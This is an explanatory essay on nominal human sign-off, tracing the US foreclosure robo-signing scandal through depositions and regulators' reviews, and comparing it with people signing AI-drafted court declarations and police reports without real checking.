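# Rubber-stamp human sign-off on automated outputs at scale

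## What a human sign-off claims

A human sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of an output before it takes effect. Organisations use it to have a person vouch for work that came from elsewhere, whether from a junior colleague, an outside contractor, a database or an AI system. Very often the sign-off is also an attestation, a signed statement that something is true or that somebody has checked it. Other people rely on that statement and can seldom repeat the check. A judge who reads a bank's sworn figures has no access to the bank's ledgers, and a prosecutor who reads a police report was not at the scene.

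One of the best-documented failures of sign-off occurred in the United States after 2007, when mortgage defaults rose and lenders tried to repossess homes in very large numbers. Employees of the big mortgage companies signed court papers in bulk without doing the review they were attesting to, a practice that became known as robo-signing. In a 2013 opinion, Adkins, a Maryland judge, quoted the usual definition, "mass-producing affidavits for foreclosures without having knowledge of or verifying the facts". In February 2012 five of the largest companies settled with federal and state officials for about $25 billion of relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* (2014). The settlement also covered many other problems, including excessive fees and lost paperwork, but employees' sworn accounts of how they worked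 had helped to prompt the investigations.

The problem has come back with AI. Software now drafts documents in minutes, and the usual safeguard is again a person who signs.

### Truth, checking and responsibility

Someone who signs off on a document may be claiming that its content is true or that they have checked it, or they may be accepting responsibility for it, whatever it contains. People conflate these in everyday speech, but any of them can hold without the others. A clerk can sign an accurate statement without reading it, a careful reviewer can check every line and still miss an error, and a manager can be responsible for thousands of pages that nobody expects her to have opened.

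Legal drafting tends to be more careful. Local News Matters reported that California has had special rules since January 1, 2026 for police reports that AI wrote in whole or in part. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, the officer's signature must verify that the officer reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. Legislators evidently did not think that either statement implied the other. Maine's rule for lawyers requires a firm claim to have read the paper but a much weaker claim about its truth. Levy (2011) quoted the rule in *HSBC Mortgage Services, Inc. v. Murphy*. A lawyer who signs a court paper represents that he or she has read it and that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, "there is good ground to support it".

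People who sign a document are responsible for it even if they haven't read it. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, reminds lawyers in her standing procedures that whoever signs a paper "remains fully responsible for its content" even if generative AI drafted it, according to *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*. The court in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) took the same view and publicly reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor, over fabricated quotations in a brief he had drafted with an AI tool and not verified. Someone other than the signer can also have to pay. In *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011), which Justia summarises, a court ordered Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored buyer of mortgages, to pay a homeowner's legal costs over a bad-faith affidavit. An employee of a different company, GMAC, had signed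 it, and the court declined to hold GMAC in contempt.

Courts have insisted that signers check the facts even where nobody doubted that the document was true. New York Appellate Digest's *Summary Judgment Can Not Be Granted Based on Affidavit By Someone with No Personal Knowledge* (2013) describes a lender that dropped its foreclosure case because the officer who signed its affidavit did not know the facts. The homeowner then asked for judgment based on the lender's papers. The appeal court held that such an affidavit cannot support a judgment for anyone, even when the facts are undisputed.

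### How an affidavit stands in for a witness

An affidavit is a written statement that its signer swears is true, for use as evidence in court. Courts generally want evidence, including affidavits, to come from people who know the facts themselves, a requirement called personal knowledge. Florida District Courts of Appeal (2022) quoted a typical version of this rule, which applied to affidavits opposing a judgment without trial. The signer must have personal knowledge, set out facts that would be admissible in evidence, and be competent to testify to them.

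This demand is hard to meet for a mortgage. One company may have made the loan, a second may own it and a third may collect the payments, so no single person has seen the whole history. The law therefore accepts knowledge that a signer gets from business records. Levy, writing for Maine's highest court, called the information in foreclosure affidavits "largely derivative" because the signer gets it from a company's files, not from witnessing the events.

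The concession comes with conditions. Records are hearsay (statements made outside court that a party offers as proof), and Maine admits them only through a witness who can explain how the business produced them. That witness has to establish four things:

- someone with knowledge of the event supplied the information at or near the time;
- the business kept the record in the course of its regular activity;
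- making records of that type was its regular practice;
- nothing about the source or the method of preparation suggests that the record is untrustworthy.

The witness should also be "intimately involved in the daily operation" of the business. New York judges have sometimes asked for less. New York Appellate Digest reports that one court held, over a dissent, that a signer need not have personal knowledge of each fact in an affidavit about a borrower's default. But in another New York case, *In This Foreclosure Action, Plaintiff's Counsel's Affidavit, Which Was Based Solely Upon Reading the Complaint*, the lender's lawyer had read only the lender's complaint, and the court found that his affidavit proved nothing about the default. At a minimum, then, personal knowledge in a foreclosure means that the signer has looked at the records and knows enough about how the company keeps them to vouch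 for them.

How much the affidavit matters depends on the state. In a nonjudicial foreclosure the lender sells the home under a power set out in state law, with little or no court involvement. In a judicial foreclosure the lender has to sue, but a judge can grant summary judgment, which decides the case without a trial, if the papers show no genuine dispute over the facts. The facts of a foreclosure are few and mostly on paper. In New York a lender must produce the mortgage, the unpaid note (the borrower's signed promise to repay) and evidence of default, which can be an affidavit. If the homeowner offers nothing to rebut the affidavit, no disputed facts remain for a trial to settle.

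The usual document in a foreclosure is an affidavit of indebtedness. According to the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), by the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators, the affidavit typically names the loan's owner, gives the default status and lists the principal, interest, penalties and fees due. It is often the main basis on which a court may order a foreclosure without in-person testimony. In one case described in an Illinois court opinion, Jennette Hall, a foreclosure specialist at a company that handled loans for Fannie Mae, swore before a notary in February 2016 to the amounts a borrower owed and to her personal knowledge of the facts. Fannie Mae filed the affidavit with its motion for judgment in June 2017. A live witness would have faced questions about where the numbers came from and whether they were still right. Unless the homeowner objects,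 nobody asks those questions about an affidavit, so the court depends on whatever checking the signer did.

### Servicers and the rise in defaults

Most of the companies that produced these affidavits were servicers, which collect mortgage payments and foreclose on behalf of the loan's owner. While borrowers pay, the work is routine. The servicer passes the money to investors, manages the funds held for taxes and insurance, and sends out statements. But when a borrower defaults, staff have to contact the borrower, consider whether to modify the loan, and assemble a legal case if that fails.

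After 2007, mortgage servicers did not have enough staff to handle the number of defaults. At the end of 2010, the Federal Reserve and other regulators counted nearly 54 million outstanding first mortgages, of which about 2.4 million were in foreclosure and another two million were at least 90 days overdue. The 14 servicers that the regulators examined each handled between 100 and more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month, depending on their size. Some of those actions were nonjudicial, but the ones that went to court needed sworn papers, often more than one set. In *HSBC v. Murphy*, the lender filed three affidavits on one house in Auburn, Maine, and lost its judgment on appeal. The regulators found that the people who signed often had not personally checked the documents.

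### Nominal and meaningful review

A meaningful review is done by someone who has the time, information, skill and authority to change the result, and who uses them. A nominal review leaves a record of approval but could not have changed the result. Laws on automated decisions differ in how they draw this line, but most of what matters can be tested by asking whether the review could have changed the result, and whether it would have done so if the output were wrong.

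The first part of the claim concerns the reviewer's position. Someone who sees only a signature page, or who has no power to send a document back, cannot change anything, however conscientious he is. In an extreme case, *HSBC v. Murphy*, one of the lender's managers swore an affidavit on September 10, 2008 that listed the balance due as of January 29, 2009. No one could have checked that balance on the day of signing. Levy would not find fraud on such a thin record, but the court called the lender's affidavits "inherently untrustworthy" and set the judgment aside.

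The second part concerns what the reviewer does, which is harder to check from the outside. A high agreement rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer approves unchanged, shows very little about this. Suppose that 10 affidavits in a batch of 1,000 contain an error. A perfect reviewer approves 990 and someone who reads nothing approves all 1,000, so their agreement rates are 99% and 100%. They differ only on the 10 bad documents, which nobody has labelled as bad. For the same reason, a batch that happens to be free of errors is no evidence that anyone read it.

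### An expert signs an AI draft

In January 2025, the federal district court in Minnesota refused to consider a sworn declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies communication and misinformation. Minnesota's attorney general had submitted it to defend a state law restricting election deepfakes. Hancock had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to help draft the declaration, which cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He had reviewed the draft before signing it but had not noticed the errors.

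Hancock told the court that he stood by the substance of his declaration, including the points that rested on the invented articles. Judge Laura Provinzino was willing to assume that he was right and that the mistake was innocent, but she still excluded the declaration. She wrote that signing under penalty of perjury is "not a mere formality". It troubled her that Hancock normally ran the citations in his academic articles through reference software but had skipped that step for a document under oath. The ruling left open whether his argument was true, but his claim to have checked it did not hold up, and the attorney general, whose office had not known about the false citations, lost the testimony.

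On the two-part test, Hancock's review could have changed the result, because he had the expertise, the software and complete control over the text, but it did not do so when the output was wrong. He had only one document to check, so he could not blame the volume of work, as a signer in a foreclosure department might. This suggests that volume is only part of the explanation for nominal review.

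Servicers filled in foreclosure affidavits from templates and databases, while a generative model composes new text. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that tools like Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer then fills in some blanks and submits the edited version. A Texas sheriff's office told 404 Media that a draft takes about five minutes and that the deputy must sign digitally before using it (*Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock to Search*). In Heber City, Utah, Draft One produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because a Disney film had been playing in the background, according to the OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026).

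An affidavit form has spaces for a name, a balance and a late fee, so a mistake in filling it in is a wrong entry, which a reviewer can check against one line in the servicer's system. An officer reviewing a generated narrative has to compare every sentence with the recording or with memory, and most false sentences will be far more plausible than the one about a frog in the Heber City report. Both kinds of document share a weakness, which is that the signer's account of the checking is standard wording written before any checking has happened. In robo-signed affidavits, the false statement was often the template sentence in which the signer claimed personal knowledge. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes Draft One, found in its investigation that the product prompts the officer to sign a ready-made acknowledgement of having reviewed the report and made the necessary edits.

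### Where opinions divide

Some writers consider the signature a formality as long as the signed record is accurate. On this view, an unread affidavit that states the right debt for a borrower in default misleads nobody about anything important. Others think that review becomes less thorough when organisations neglect it, and that rules about staffing, training and authority can keep reviewers checking properly. More sceptical writers hold that required human review gives false assurance, because people cannot do what the rules demand and their signatures make a poor system look supervised.

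Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions. The first is volume, or how many outputs one person can properly check in the hours available. The second is ability, since reviewers with plenty of time may still miss a machine's errors. The third is incentive, since pay, quotas and penalties can push a signer towards reading or towards speed. The fourth is audit, or whether anyone can tell afterwards that a review took place. EFF found that close to impossible with Draft One, which did not keep the original draft, so nobody could compare it with the report the officer signed. California now requires police departments to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report.

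## How court papers came to be signed unread

Jeffrey Stephan signed the bad-faith affidavit in *Bradbury*, a Maine foreclosure, for the servicer GMAC. On June 7, 2010, homeowner Nicole Bradbury's lawyer, Thomas Cox, questioned him under oath in a Pennsylvania law office. The transcript, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), covers almost every step from drafting an affidavit to returning it to the lawyer who would file it.

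Stephan had worked for mortgage companies since 1992 and for GMAC since 2004. In 2008 he took charge of its document execution team, 14 people who prepared foreclosure papers for signature. As a limited signing officer, he was the only person on the team with authority to sign. Another team leader had trained him for three days, without written materials, to check documents against GMAC's computer records. Nobody had trained him in summary judgment, the procedure that many of his affidavits supported, but he knew that judges relied on the affidavits.

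### One affidavit at GMAC

The Bradbury affidavit bore the date August 5, 2009, and Stephan had no memory of signing it. He could describe only his usual practice, which he said had not changed since then. An affidavit for summary judgment went through these steps:

1. An outside lawyer drafted the affidavit, including the figures for the debt, and uploaded it to a system that GMAC shared with its lawyers.
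2. A member of Stephan's team printed it, filled in the remaining blanks and stamped his name and title on it.
3. Staff brought it to his cubicle in a folder with other documents.
4. Stephan compared the main figures with Fiserv, GMAC's loan database, and signed.
5. Staff took it to one of about six notaries in the department, who notarized it without Stephan present.
6. Staff sent it by courier to the lawyer who had asked for it.

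At the fourth step, Stephan looked at the principal, interest, late charges and escrow balance (money held for taxes and insurance), though he did not check the escrow to the penny. He also looked at the due date, the borrower's name and whether he had authority to sign for the company on the form. He did not read every paragraph. When Cox asked, Stephan agreed that he did not know whether any other part of the affidavits was true.

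The affidavit Stephan signed in Bradbury's case came with four exhibits: the note, the mortgage, the assignment that transferred them, and a letter demanding payment. These were the lender's evidence that it had the right to foreclose, and Stephan swore that the copy of the note was true and correct. He testified that he normally neither inspected the exhibits nor checked that they were all there, and that nobody else in his department did either.

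He also swore that the loan records were under his custody and control, but he only had access to them on a screen. He had never worked in the unit that received payments, and he did not know how its staff entered them in the database or how GMAC made sure the entries were right. Maine's highest court wanted a witness who could explain how a business produced its records, and judging by this testimony, Stephan could not have done so.

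Notarization was as perfunctory as signing. A notary confirms who signed a document and, for an affidavit, administers the oath, but Stephan did not appear before one. He had said in an earlier deposition that notaries commonly completed a document the day after he signed it, according to *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at HUD, the US housing department. Ally was GMAC's new name. Nobody administered an oath, so the notaries were certifying oaths that had not been taken.

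Stephan said he compared the figures on every summary judgment affidavit, and estimated that each took him five to ten minutes. ProPublica, a news organisation that collected the robo-signing depositions, reported that neither he nor his team verified the information, a stronger claim than the June transcript supports. His comparison might have caught a balance that a lawyer had miscopied from GMAC's records, but it would have missed an error in the records themselves, such as a payment credited to the wrong account, because the affidavit would have matched them.

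Stephan signed so many documents that the figure of five to ten minutes per affidavit is hard to accept. About 400 new requests reached his team each day, and he put his monthly total at 6,000 to 8,000 documents. He accepted that it might have been 10,000 in December 2009 and assumed it had been higher still in August, when he signed the Bradbury affidavit. At five minutes each, a person can check fewer than 100 affidavits in an eight-hour day. But the 400 included deeds, mortgage assignments and other papers that may have needed less time, and Stephan kept no log of what he signed. The HUD Office of Inspector General later wrote that he signed 400 affidavits a day, but in the June deposition he was talking about documents of every kind, so the number of affidavits was lower by an unknown amount.

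### Relying on the next person

Stephan confirmed that he relied on GMAC's outside lawyers to make sure that the documents were accurate. But a lawyer who files for foreclosure needs an affidavit from the servicer because the lawyer has no first-hand knowledge of what the borrower paid. Stephan compared only a few figures and accepted the rest of the lawyer's draft, so most of the text could be signed without either of them checking the evidence.

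Stephan's employees did not check the figures either. In his Florida deposition the previous December, he had said that they "do not go into the system and verify the information as accurate". Cox had to read that sentence back to him to get an answer, because Julia Pitney, a lawyer for GMAC and Fannie Mae, kept telling Stephan not to describe how his team prepared an affidavit, arguing that this was confidential between a client and its lawyers. Homeowners therefore had to press to find out whether anyone had checked the sworn figures, and few foreclosure defendants had a lawyer who would do so.

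Each person in the chain could assume someone else had done the checking. The staff who stamped Stephan's name knew he would see the document, and the notaries knew his signature. The lawyer received a notarized statement from a company officer, and the judge received it from the lawyer. The process didn't require anyone to lie to a colleague, and the affidavit looked more reliable at each step.

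Some of the people signers relied on were no more careful. According to ProPublica's summary of her testimony, Kelly Scott, a former legal assistant at the Law Offices of David J. Stern, a firm that handled foreclosures in bulk, said that staff left mistakes uncorrected because they assumed a judge wouldn't notice. She also said that the office manager signed files without reviewing them and taught others to forge her signature. A lawyer for the firm denied any misconduct. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank, who did not read every document she signed, testified that she relied on a contractor, Lender Processing Services, to vet the information. The Federal Reserve and other regulators examined that contractor and took formal action against it because of problems they found in how its subsidiaries signed documents.

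### Eight managers at Chase

Three weeks before Stephan's deposition, a homeowner's lawyer in a Florida case questioned Beth Ann Cottrell, an operations supervisor at Chase Home Finance. In the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell* (2010), she said that she and seven other managers signed about 18,000 documents of all kinds a month. Split evenly, that is about 2,250 each, roughly a third of Stephan's load. Yet Cottrell described less checking than Stephan did. She called her review "more or less signing the document unless it's questionable", and a document counted as questionable if an employee brought it to her with a question.

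Chase divided the work differently from GMAC. The outside lawyer wrote the text, and Chase employees called operations specialists looked up the amounts and filled them in. They went to Cottrell when figures did not balance or when they doubted that Chase had authority to sign for another company. Many organisations have trained staff handle routine cases and a manager review the exceptions. This can be a sensible use of the manager's time, provided that the document describes the process honestly. In her affidavit, however, Cottrell stated that she had personal knowledge of the facts.

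She agreed that she did not have personal knowledge of everything in the affidavit. When asked whether she knew that no important fact was in dispute, she said yes, because her staff would otherwise have brought the case to her. She had looked at nothing outside the affidavit to confirm this. She took her staff's silence as evidence that somebody had checked and found nothing wrong, though it was equally consistent with nobody having checked. ProPublica quoted her as saying that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

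Cottrell had not seen the note or the mortgage when she swore that Chase was entitled to enforce them. On the morning of her deposition she opened Chase's image archive and, as far as she could recall, found two versions of the note for different amounts, one of them stamped void. She guessed that the void copy was a mistake that someone had corrected, and she may well have been right, but she had not yet asked anyone. She had signed the affidavit without knowing that there were two versions, which a look at the file might have shown her.

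The HUD Office of Inspector General interviewed 16 people at Chase. Its report, *JPMorgan Chase Bank N.A. Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), describes an unnamed supervisor whose deposition has the same case number as Cottrell's. She said that affidavits usually reached her open at the signature page and that she checked only that page. Other supervisors said they looked for blanks or confirmed their signing authority. None of the four whose interviews the report describes had verified the amounts.

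The supervisors trusted the specialists to have checked the affidavits, but the specialists were also short of time. Chase expected each specialist to prepare 40 affidavits a day, but five said they prepared 70 or more, and some found between 100 and 700 waiting in their in-boxes. One specialist took her affidavits to whichever supervisors signed the quickest. Chase had closed its quality control division in 2008, and after that nobody independently reviewed the specialists' work before it went for signature.

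An outside company, First American, produced these documents for Chase until September 2009. Chase then hired the company's staff, including Cottrell, and kept its procedures, except that supervisors and notaries now sat at the same table so that a notary was present for each signature. Cottrell testified that she took an oath or made a verbal acknowledgement when she signed. Chase had fixed how the documents were notarized, which an outsider could easily observe, but had not changed how supervisors reviewed them.

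### What examiners found at 14 servicers

Depositions are a poor guide to how common a practice is, because homeowners' lawyers chose whom to question and sought out people who signed many documents. The Federal Reserve and the other banking regulators conducted a broader review in the last quarter of 2010. Their examiners visited 14 servicers that together handled more than two-thirds of the market, interviewed staff, read the companies' assessments of their own procedures and examined about 2,800 foreclosure files.

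The examiners chose some files because the borrower had complained or the area had many foreclosures, and picked the rest on their own judgement. Borrowers in these files were seriously behind on their payments, but because the sample was not random, the regulators declined to estimate how many foreclosures should not have gone ahead. They ordered each servicer to hire an independent firm to find out. The findings about signing rest mostly on the interviews and the self-assessments, since a file contains a signature but no sign of whether the signer read the page. That is weaker evidence than direct observation, although employees and companies had little reason to invent failings of this sort.

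Most of the servicers had adopted procedures that sped up signing at the expense of review. At most of them, notaries broke state rules. Some documents recorded an oath that nobody had administered. The examiners linked these problems to staffing. Most servicers had too few staff or had recently added inexperienced ones, and most did not have enough people to check documents for accuracy. Signers, notaries and the quality control staff who should have caught their mistakes were inadequately trained.

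For most servicers, the examiners could not clearly trace the figures in an affidavit back to the company's records. Balances change as interest and fees accrue, so a figure that was right at signing will not match the database a year later. Without a saved copy of what the database showed at signing, nobody could later establish whether the signer had the right figure, and the signer's word was the only evidence of a check. The companies' internal audits had missed the problem.

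The regulators also examined the outside law firms, and their findings undercut Stephan's reason for trusting those firms. All 14 servicers relied heavily on outside lawyers and contractors without adequate oversight. Some had no written contract with the firms that prepared their affidavits. Many hired a firm because a loan's investors had approved it, without vetting the firm themselves. Servicers that monitored their lawyers often measured how promptly the firms responded but seldom checked whether the documents were correct. Some firms changed the content of affidavits without telling the servicer.

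One result was inaccurate affidavits about lost notes. A lender that cannot find the borrower's original note can file an affidavit saying so. Examiners who visited the document stores found that servicers generally had their notes, but that in some cases law firms had told courts a note was lost or destroyed when proper documentation existed. A phone call to the document store would probably have prevented this.

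### Volumes and controls at the five largest servicers

HUD investigated because its Federal Housing Administration insures mortgages and pays the lender's claim when an insured loan ends in foreclosure. In the two years to September 2010, it paid five large servicers (Ally, Bank of America, Chase, CitiMortgage and Wells Fargo) $4.1 billion on 34,357 claims from jurisdictions where foreclosure goes through a court. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) gives these totals and draws together separate reviews of the five servicers. It concludes that none had effective control over its foreclosure process, and that at all five, people routinely swore to personal knowledge without looking at the source documents.

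The investigators had trouble getting testimony and data. At Ally, employees cited the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and gave no testimony. Wells Fargo's lawyers interviewed signers first, and company managers and lawyers then sat in on many of the investigators' interviews. Bank of America's lawyers stopped employees mid-answer, and the investigators never received much of the bank's data. Because the companies were negotiating a settlement with the Justice Department, the inspector general did not show them the drafts, so the published findings lack their replies.

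The volumes on record for the five companies come from different kinds of evidence and do not allow a ranking:

| Servicer | Documents signed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ally (GMAC) | About 400 a day, one signer | Stephan's testimony |
| Bank of America | 809,000 in two years; 31,000 to 78,000 for each of the ten busiest signers | Incomplete company logs |
| Chase | About 18,000 a month, eight managers | Cottrell's testimony |
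| CitiMortgage | 60 to 200 a day for some signers | Employees' estimates |
| Wells Fargo | Up to 600 a day for some signers | Interviews |

At Wells Fargo, managers set a timetable that left little time for reading. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) quotes an email from March 2008, when the company cut the time for processing an affidavit from five to seven days to 24 to 48 hours. According to the email, signers would get their documents by 9 a.m., had to finish by noon, and were encouraged to set aside 30 minutes a day for the job. They often signed more than 100 affidavits in a morning. Notaries would receive the papers at 12:30, after the signers had finished, and had to return them by 2 p.m., so a notary who kept to the schedule could not have watched anyone sign.

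Most of the 22 signers the investigators interviewed said they checked only that their own name appeared correctly on the document. A few did verify the data, but they signed very few affidavits. Many of the signers held the title of vice president of loan documentation, which carried no duties except signing. Before joining the company, one had worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and another had worked on a factory production line. A judge who saw the title on an affidavit would have had no way to know this. Most of the signers said nothing in their education or work history had prepared them to sign affidavits, and the company gave them no training until October 2010.

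A middle manager at Wells Fargo and her staff began verifying the information in affidavits before signing them. She planned this as a two-week study to show how many people the department needed. Within a few days, so many affidavits had piled up that senior managers noticed. By her account, they told her to go back to signing without reading or verifying. Other employees said they had also warned management about the workload or about swearing to knowledge they didn't have. If these accounts are right, the company had a rough measure of how much staff real review would need and decided against it, so it is hard to blame the unread affidavits on careless clerks.

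Bank of America's signers were more inclined to believe that the documents had already been checked. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports that many of them relied on a system to ensure the documents were accurate, though none could describe it effectively. One manager testified that the vice president in charge of foreclosure had told her that someone had already verified the information and that she only needed to sign where the sticky note indicated. Bank staff in India did verify the judgment figures, but employees under oath could not explain how, and the bank gave the investigators no written procedures for that work. The signers had no way to tell whether the verification was sound.

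Employees who audited the bank's signing group for quality control testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible. A vice president in the group said that her department checked documents only for formatting and spelling. The monthly total went from about 4,000 documents in November 2009 to more than 64,000 the following April. The bank recruited signers from outside the foreclosure department, and some employees signed stacks of documents during unrelated meetings. One manager, asked about a paragraph in which she had sworn to personal knowledge, said she hadn't read it because the process was just to sign.

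A notary at the bank said that she and her colleagues thought they should be watching people sign. When she raised this, she was told she could notarize without the signer present if she knew the person and the signature. Managers also told her to stop checking the details on deeds and affidavits. The bank's logs list another employee as the notary for her own signature on two documents, a mistake anyone could have caught by glancing at the page.

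CitiMortgage is the exception among the five because it changed its practice before robo-signing became a public scandal. Until November 2009, its employees checked documents only briefly for completeness, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *CitiMortgage, Inc. Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). The company had no written procedure for signing and no record of who had signed what. Several employees said they had inherited the task with their jobs. Over the next three months, CitiMortgage moved the work to a new department of full-time signers, who reviewed the facts and figures and then signed in front of a notary. It also began to track the documents and review the process.

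The new department did not correct the affidavits already in court. In late 2010 CitiMortgage was reviewing about 10,000 of them in pending cases and expected to replace those from before the autumn of 2009. It was separately examining another 4,000 from its Dallas office because the signers might not have been in front of a notary. The reform also did not cover affidavits that some outside lawyers signed for CitiMortgage until October 2010, and the company had no process for validating what they swore. Still, CitiMortgage, a large servicer, had given signing to staff whose whole job was to check and sign, while its competitors had employees fit it in between other tasks.

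### Lawyers who sue in bulk

Debt collection produces the same kind of paper, but for smaller sums and signed by a lawyer. American courts began addressing the problem there well before the foreclosure crisis. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors from falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court applied this ban to a lawyer who had let a collection agency print his signature on mass-produced letters. He had approved the standard wording but not reviewed the individual debtors' files. The court held that the letters were misleading because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about the particular case.

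Courts came to call the missing element meaningful attorney involvement. The standard sets no minimum number of minutes or pages, but a lawyer must at least have looked at the debtor's case and used professional judgement before signing the demand. This goes further than the rule the servicers broke. Stephan and Cottrell got into trouble for claiming personal knowledge, and a more candid template might have spared them. Under the collection cases, a lawyer can mislead people without making any such claim, because the signature alone implies that a review took place.

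In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, extended the argument from letters to lawsuits when it sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm that filed very large numbers of collection cases for banks and debt buyers. The bureau alleged that automated systems and non-lawyer staff produced the suits and that the lawyers who signed them barely reviewed them, if at all. It also alleged that the firm used affidavits from people who lacked personal knowledge of the debts. In 2015 the federal court in Atlanta denied the firm's request to dismiss the case.

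The firm settled at the end of that year, so no court ruled on whether its lawyers had failed to review the suits. The settlement barred it from suing without specified documents showing that the debt was accurate and enforceable. A regulator can check that those documents are on file far more easily than it can check whether a lawyer considered the case.

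## Whether an unread signature matters when the record is accurate

In October 2010, several large servicers suspended foreclosures because of the affidavits. James Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts, "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house." In the same news report, reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *MSM Distancing Itself From Bank Party Line on Foreclosure Crisis* (2010), industry executives said that few borrowers in foreclosure denied that they had stopped paying. If they were right, courts had mostly reached the correct result from affidavits that nobody had read, which raises the question of what reading them would have achieved.

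### The case for calling it a formality

The best evidence for Dimon's view came from the regulators who later punished the banks. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies found that the borrowers in the files they reviewed were seriously behind on payments and that servicers could generally show they had authority to foreclose. When the file alone did not establish who owned the loan, further paperwork usually did.

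Some affidavits gave the wrong amount, but the differences were typically under $500. Slightly more than half of these errors favored the borrower, and servicers undercharged fees about as often as they overcharged them. This looks like carelessness rather than a scheme to inflate debts. Few judges would have refused a foreclosure over a few hundred dollars when the borrower was many months behind.

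Insisting on the formality also had drawbacks. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, warned that borrowers in default would stay in their homes indefinitely without paying, while people who had bought foreclosed homes might have to defend their titles in court. By late 2010 the average foreclosure took 450 days, up from 250 in early 2008, although the number of defaults must explain much of the increase. The regulators themselves worried that delays would leave houses empty and lower prices nearby. A writer at the economics site Econlib (2010) went further, arguing that anyone fighting for delinquent borrowers as a class was damaging the economy.

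The same argument applies to AI. If reviewers approve 99% of a system's outputs unchanged, the review only delays those outputs. If separate testing has shown that the system is accurate, the organisation might prevent more mistakes by spending the reviewers' wages on improving the system or on checking a small sample of outputs thoroughly.

This version is hard to dismiss, partly because it doesn't require anyone to lie. An organisation that thinks individual review is a waste of time can stop claiming to do it. The servicers' employees swore to personal knowledge, but the servicers could have asked courts to accept a printout from the loan database with an honest description of how they had produced it.

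### What the oath was for

Yves Smith, in *Debunking Banks' "Procedural Problems" Defense on the Foreclosure Crisis*, called the affidavits perjury and fraud on the court. When a reader replied that he had little sympathy for borrowers who really were behind, Smith asked whether he would let the police imprison everyone they arrested. Most of those people might be guilty, but a trial is meant to find out which ones are not, however confident the police are. In a foreclosure, the court is supposed to test the bank's belief that the borrower owes the money. If a signer swears to a check that never took place, the judge is only getting that same belief presented as evidence.

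Dimon's reassurance therefore assumed what the affidavits were meant to establish. Such assurances could be unreliable. According to The New York Times' *The Mortgage Morass* (2010), Bank of America announced that a "thorough review" had found no problems and that it would restart 102,000 foreclosures, but within days it admitted that it had found errors in its filings.

Borrowers in default also have a stake in who forecloses on them. Susan Wachter, a real estate professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that Dimon's answer did not address how easily the banks could prove they owned the mortgages. Brooklyn Law School's *Brooklyn Judge and Flawed Foreclosures* (2010) reports that in the same month a Brooklyn judge, Arthur Schack, dismissed a foreclosure on a home with a $492,000 mortgage. OneWest Bank had relied on an admitted robo-signer for the transfer of the mortgage, and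 Schack ruled that it had not proved ownership. The homeowner had no lawyer. But Schack left OneWest free to sue again with better evidence, so someone who thinks the signature is a formality could say the ruling only postponed the foreclosure.

That reply does not work for borrowers who should not have been in foreclosure. The examiners found a small number of these cases even in their limited sample. Some borrowers were protected by the Servicemembers Civil Relief Act, which restricts foreclosure on people in the armed forces. Others had filed for bankruptcy shortly before, or had qualified for a trial loan modification, a period of reduced payments that can lead to a permanent one. In May 2011 the Justice Department settled with two servicers, Saxon and BAC Home Loans, over allegations that they had foreclosed on active-duty servicemembers without the court orders the act requires.

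Even if a borrower in any of these situations is months behind and every figure in the affidavit is correct to the cent, the foreclosure can still be unlawful. Calling the record accurate therefore has to mean more than that its figures were correct.

This also weakens the case against unread signatures. A signer who compared a few figures with a database, as Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC said he did, would not have learned that the borrower was in the army. Consultants who later reviewed the files found that some servicers had not verified military status before starting to foreclose, and that servicing departments were slow to recognise bankruptcies. Reading the affidavit carefully would not have caught most of these mistakes, because someone had to look for them using information that was often in another department.

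### The Independent Foreclosure Review

The examiners could not estimate from their sample how often servicers made such mistakes. They also did not analyse each loan's full payment history, so they could have missed payments that a servicer misapplied before the default. They could also have missed a borrower who fell behind because an employee had said that only delinquent borrowers qualified for a modification. Their finding of serious delinquency relied largely on the servicers' own records.

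To get an answer, the regulators ordered the servicers to pay for the Independent Foreclosure Review. It covered more than four million borrowers whose homes were at any stage of foreclosure in 2009 or 2010. With the regulators' approval, each servicer hired an outside consultant to look for errors that had cost borrowers money. Borrowers could ask for a review of their files. The consultants also had to examine every file in certain high-risk groups, such as servicemembers, and samples from other groups.

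The work took much longer than planned. *Foreclosure Review* (2013), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes files with as many as 50 documents and more than 2,000 pages. One consultant used about 2,600 test questions and another used 16,000. The regulators kept revising their guidance and left important choices about sampling to the consultants, which made the results hard to compare. A full review took an average of 44 hours at four of the servicers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review* (July 2014). Stephan had spent five to ten minutes on an affidavit. The consultants were checking far more than an affidavit, but the difference in time gives some idea of how much about a foreclosure the signer never saw.

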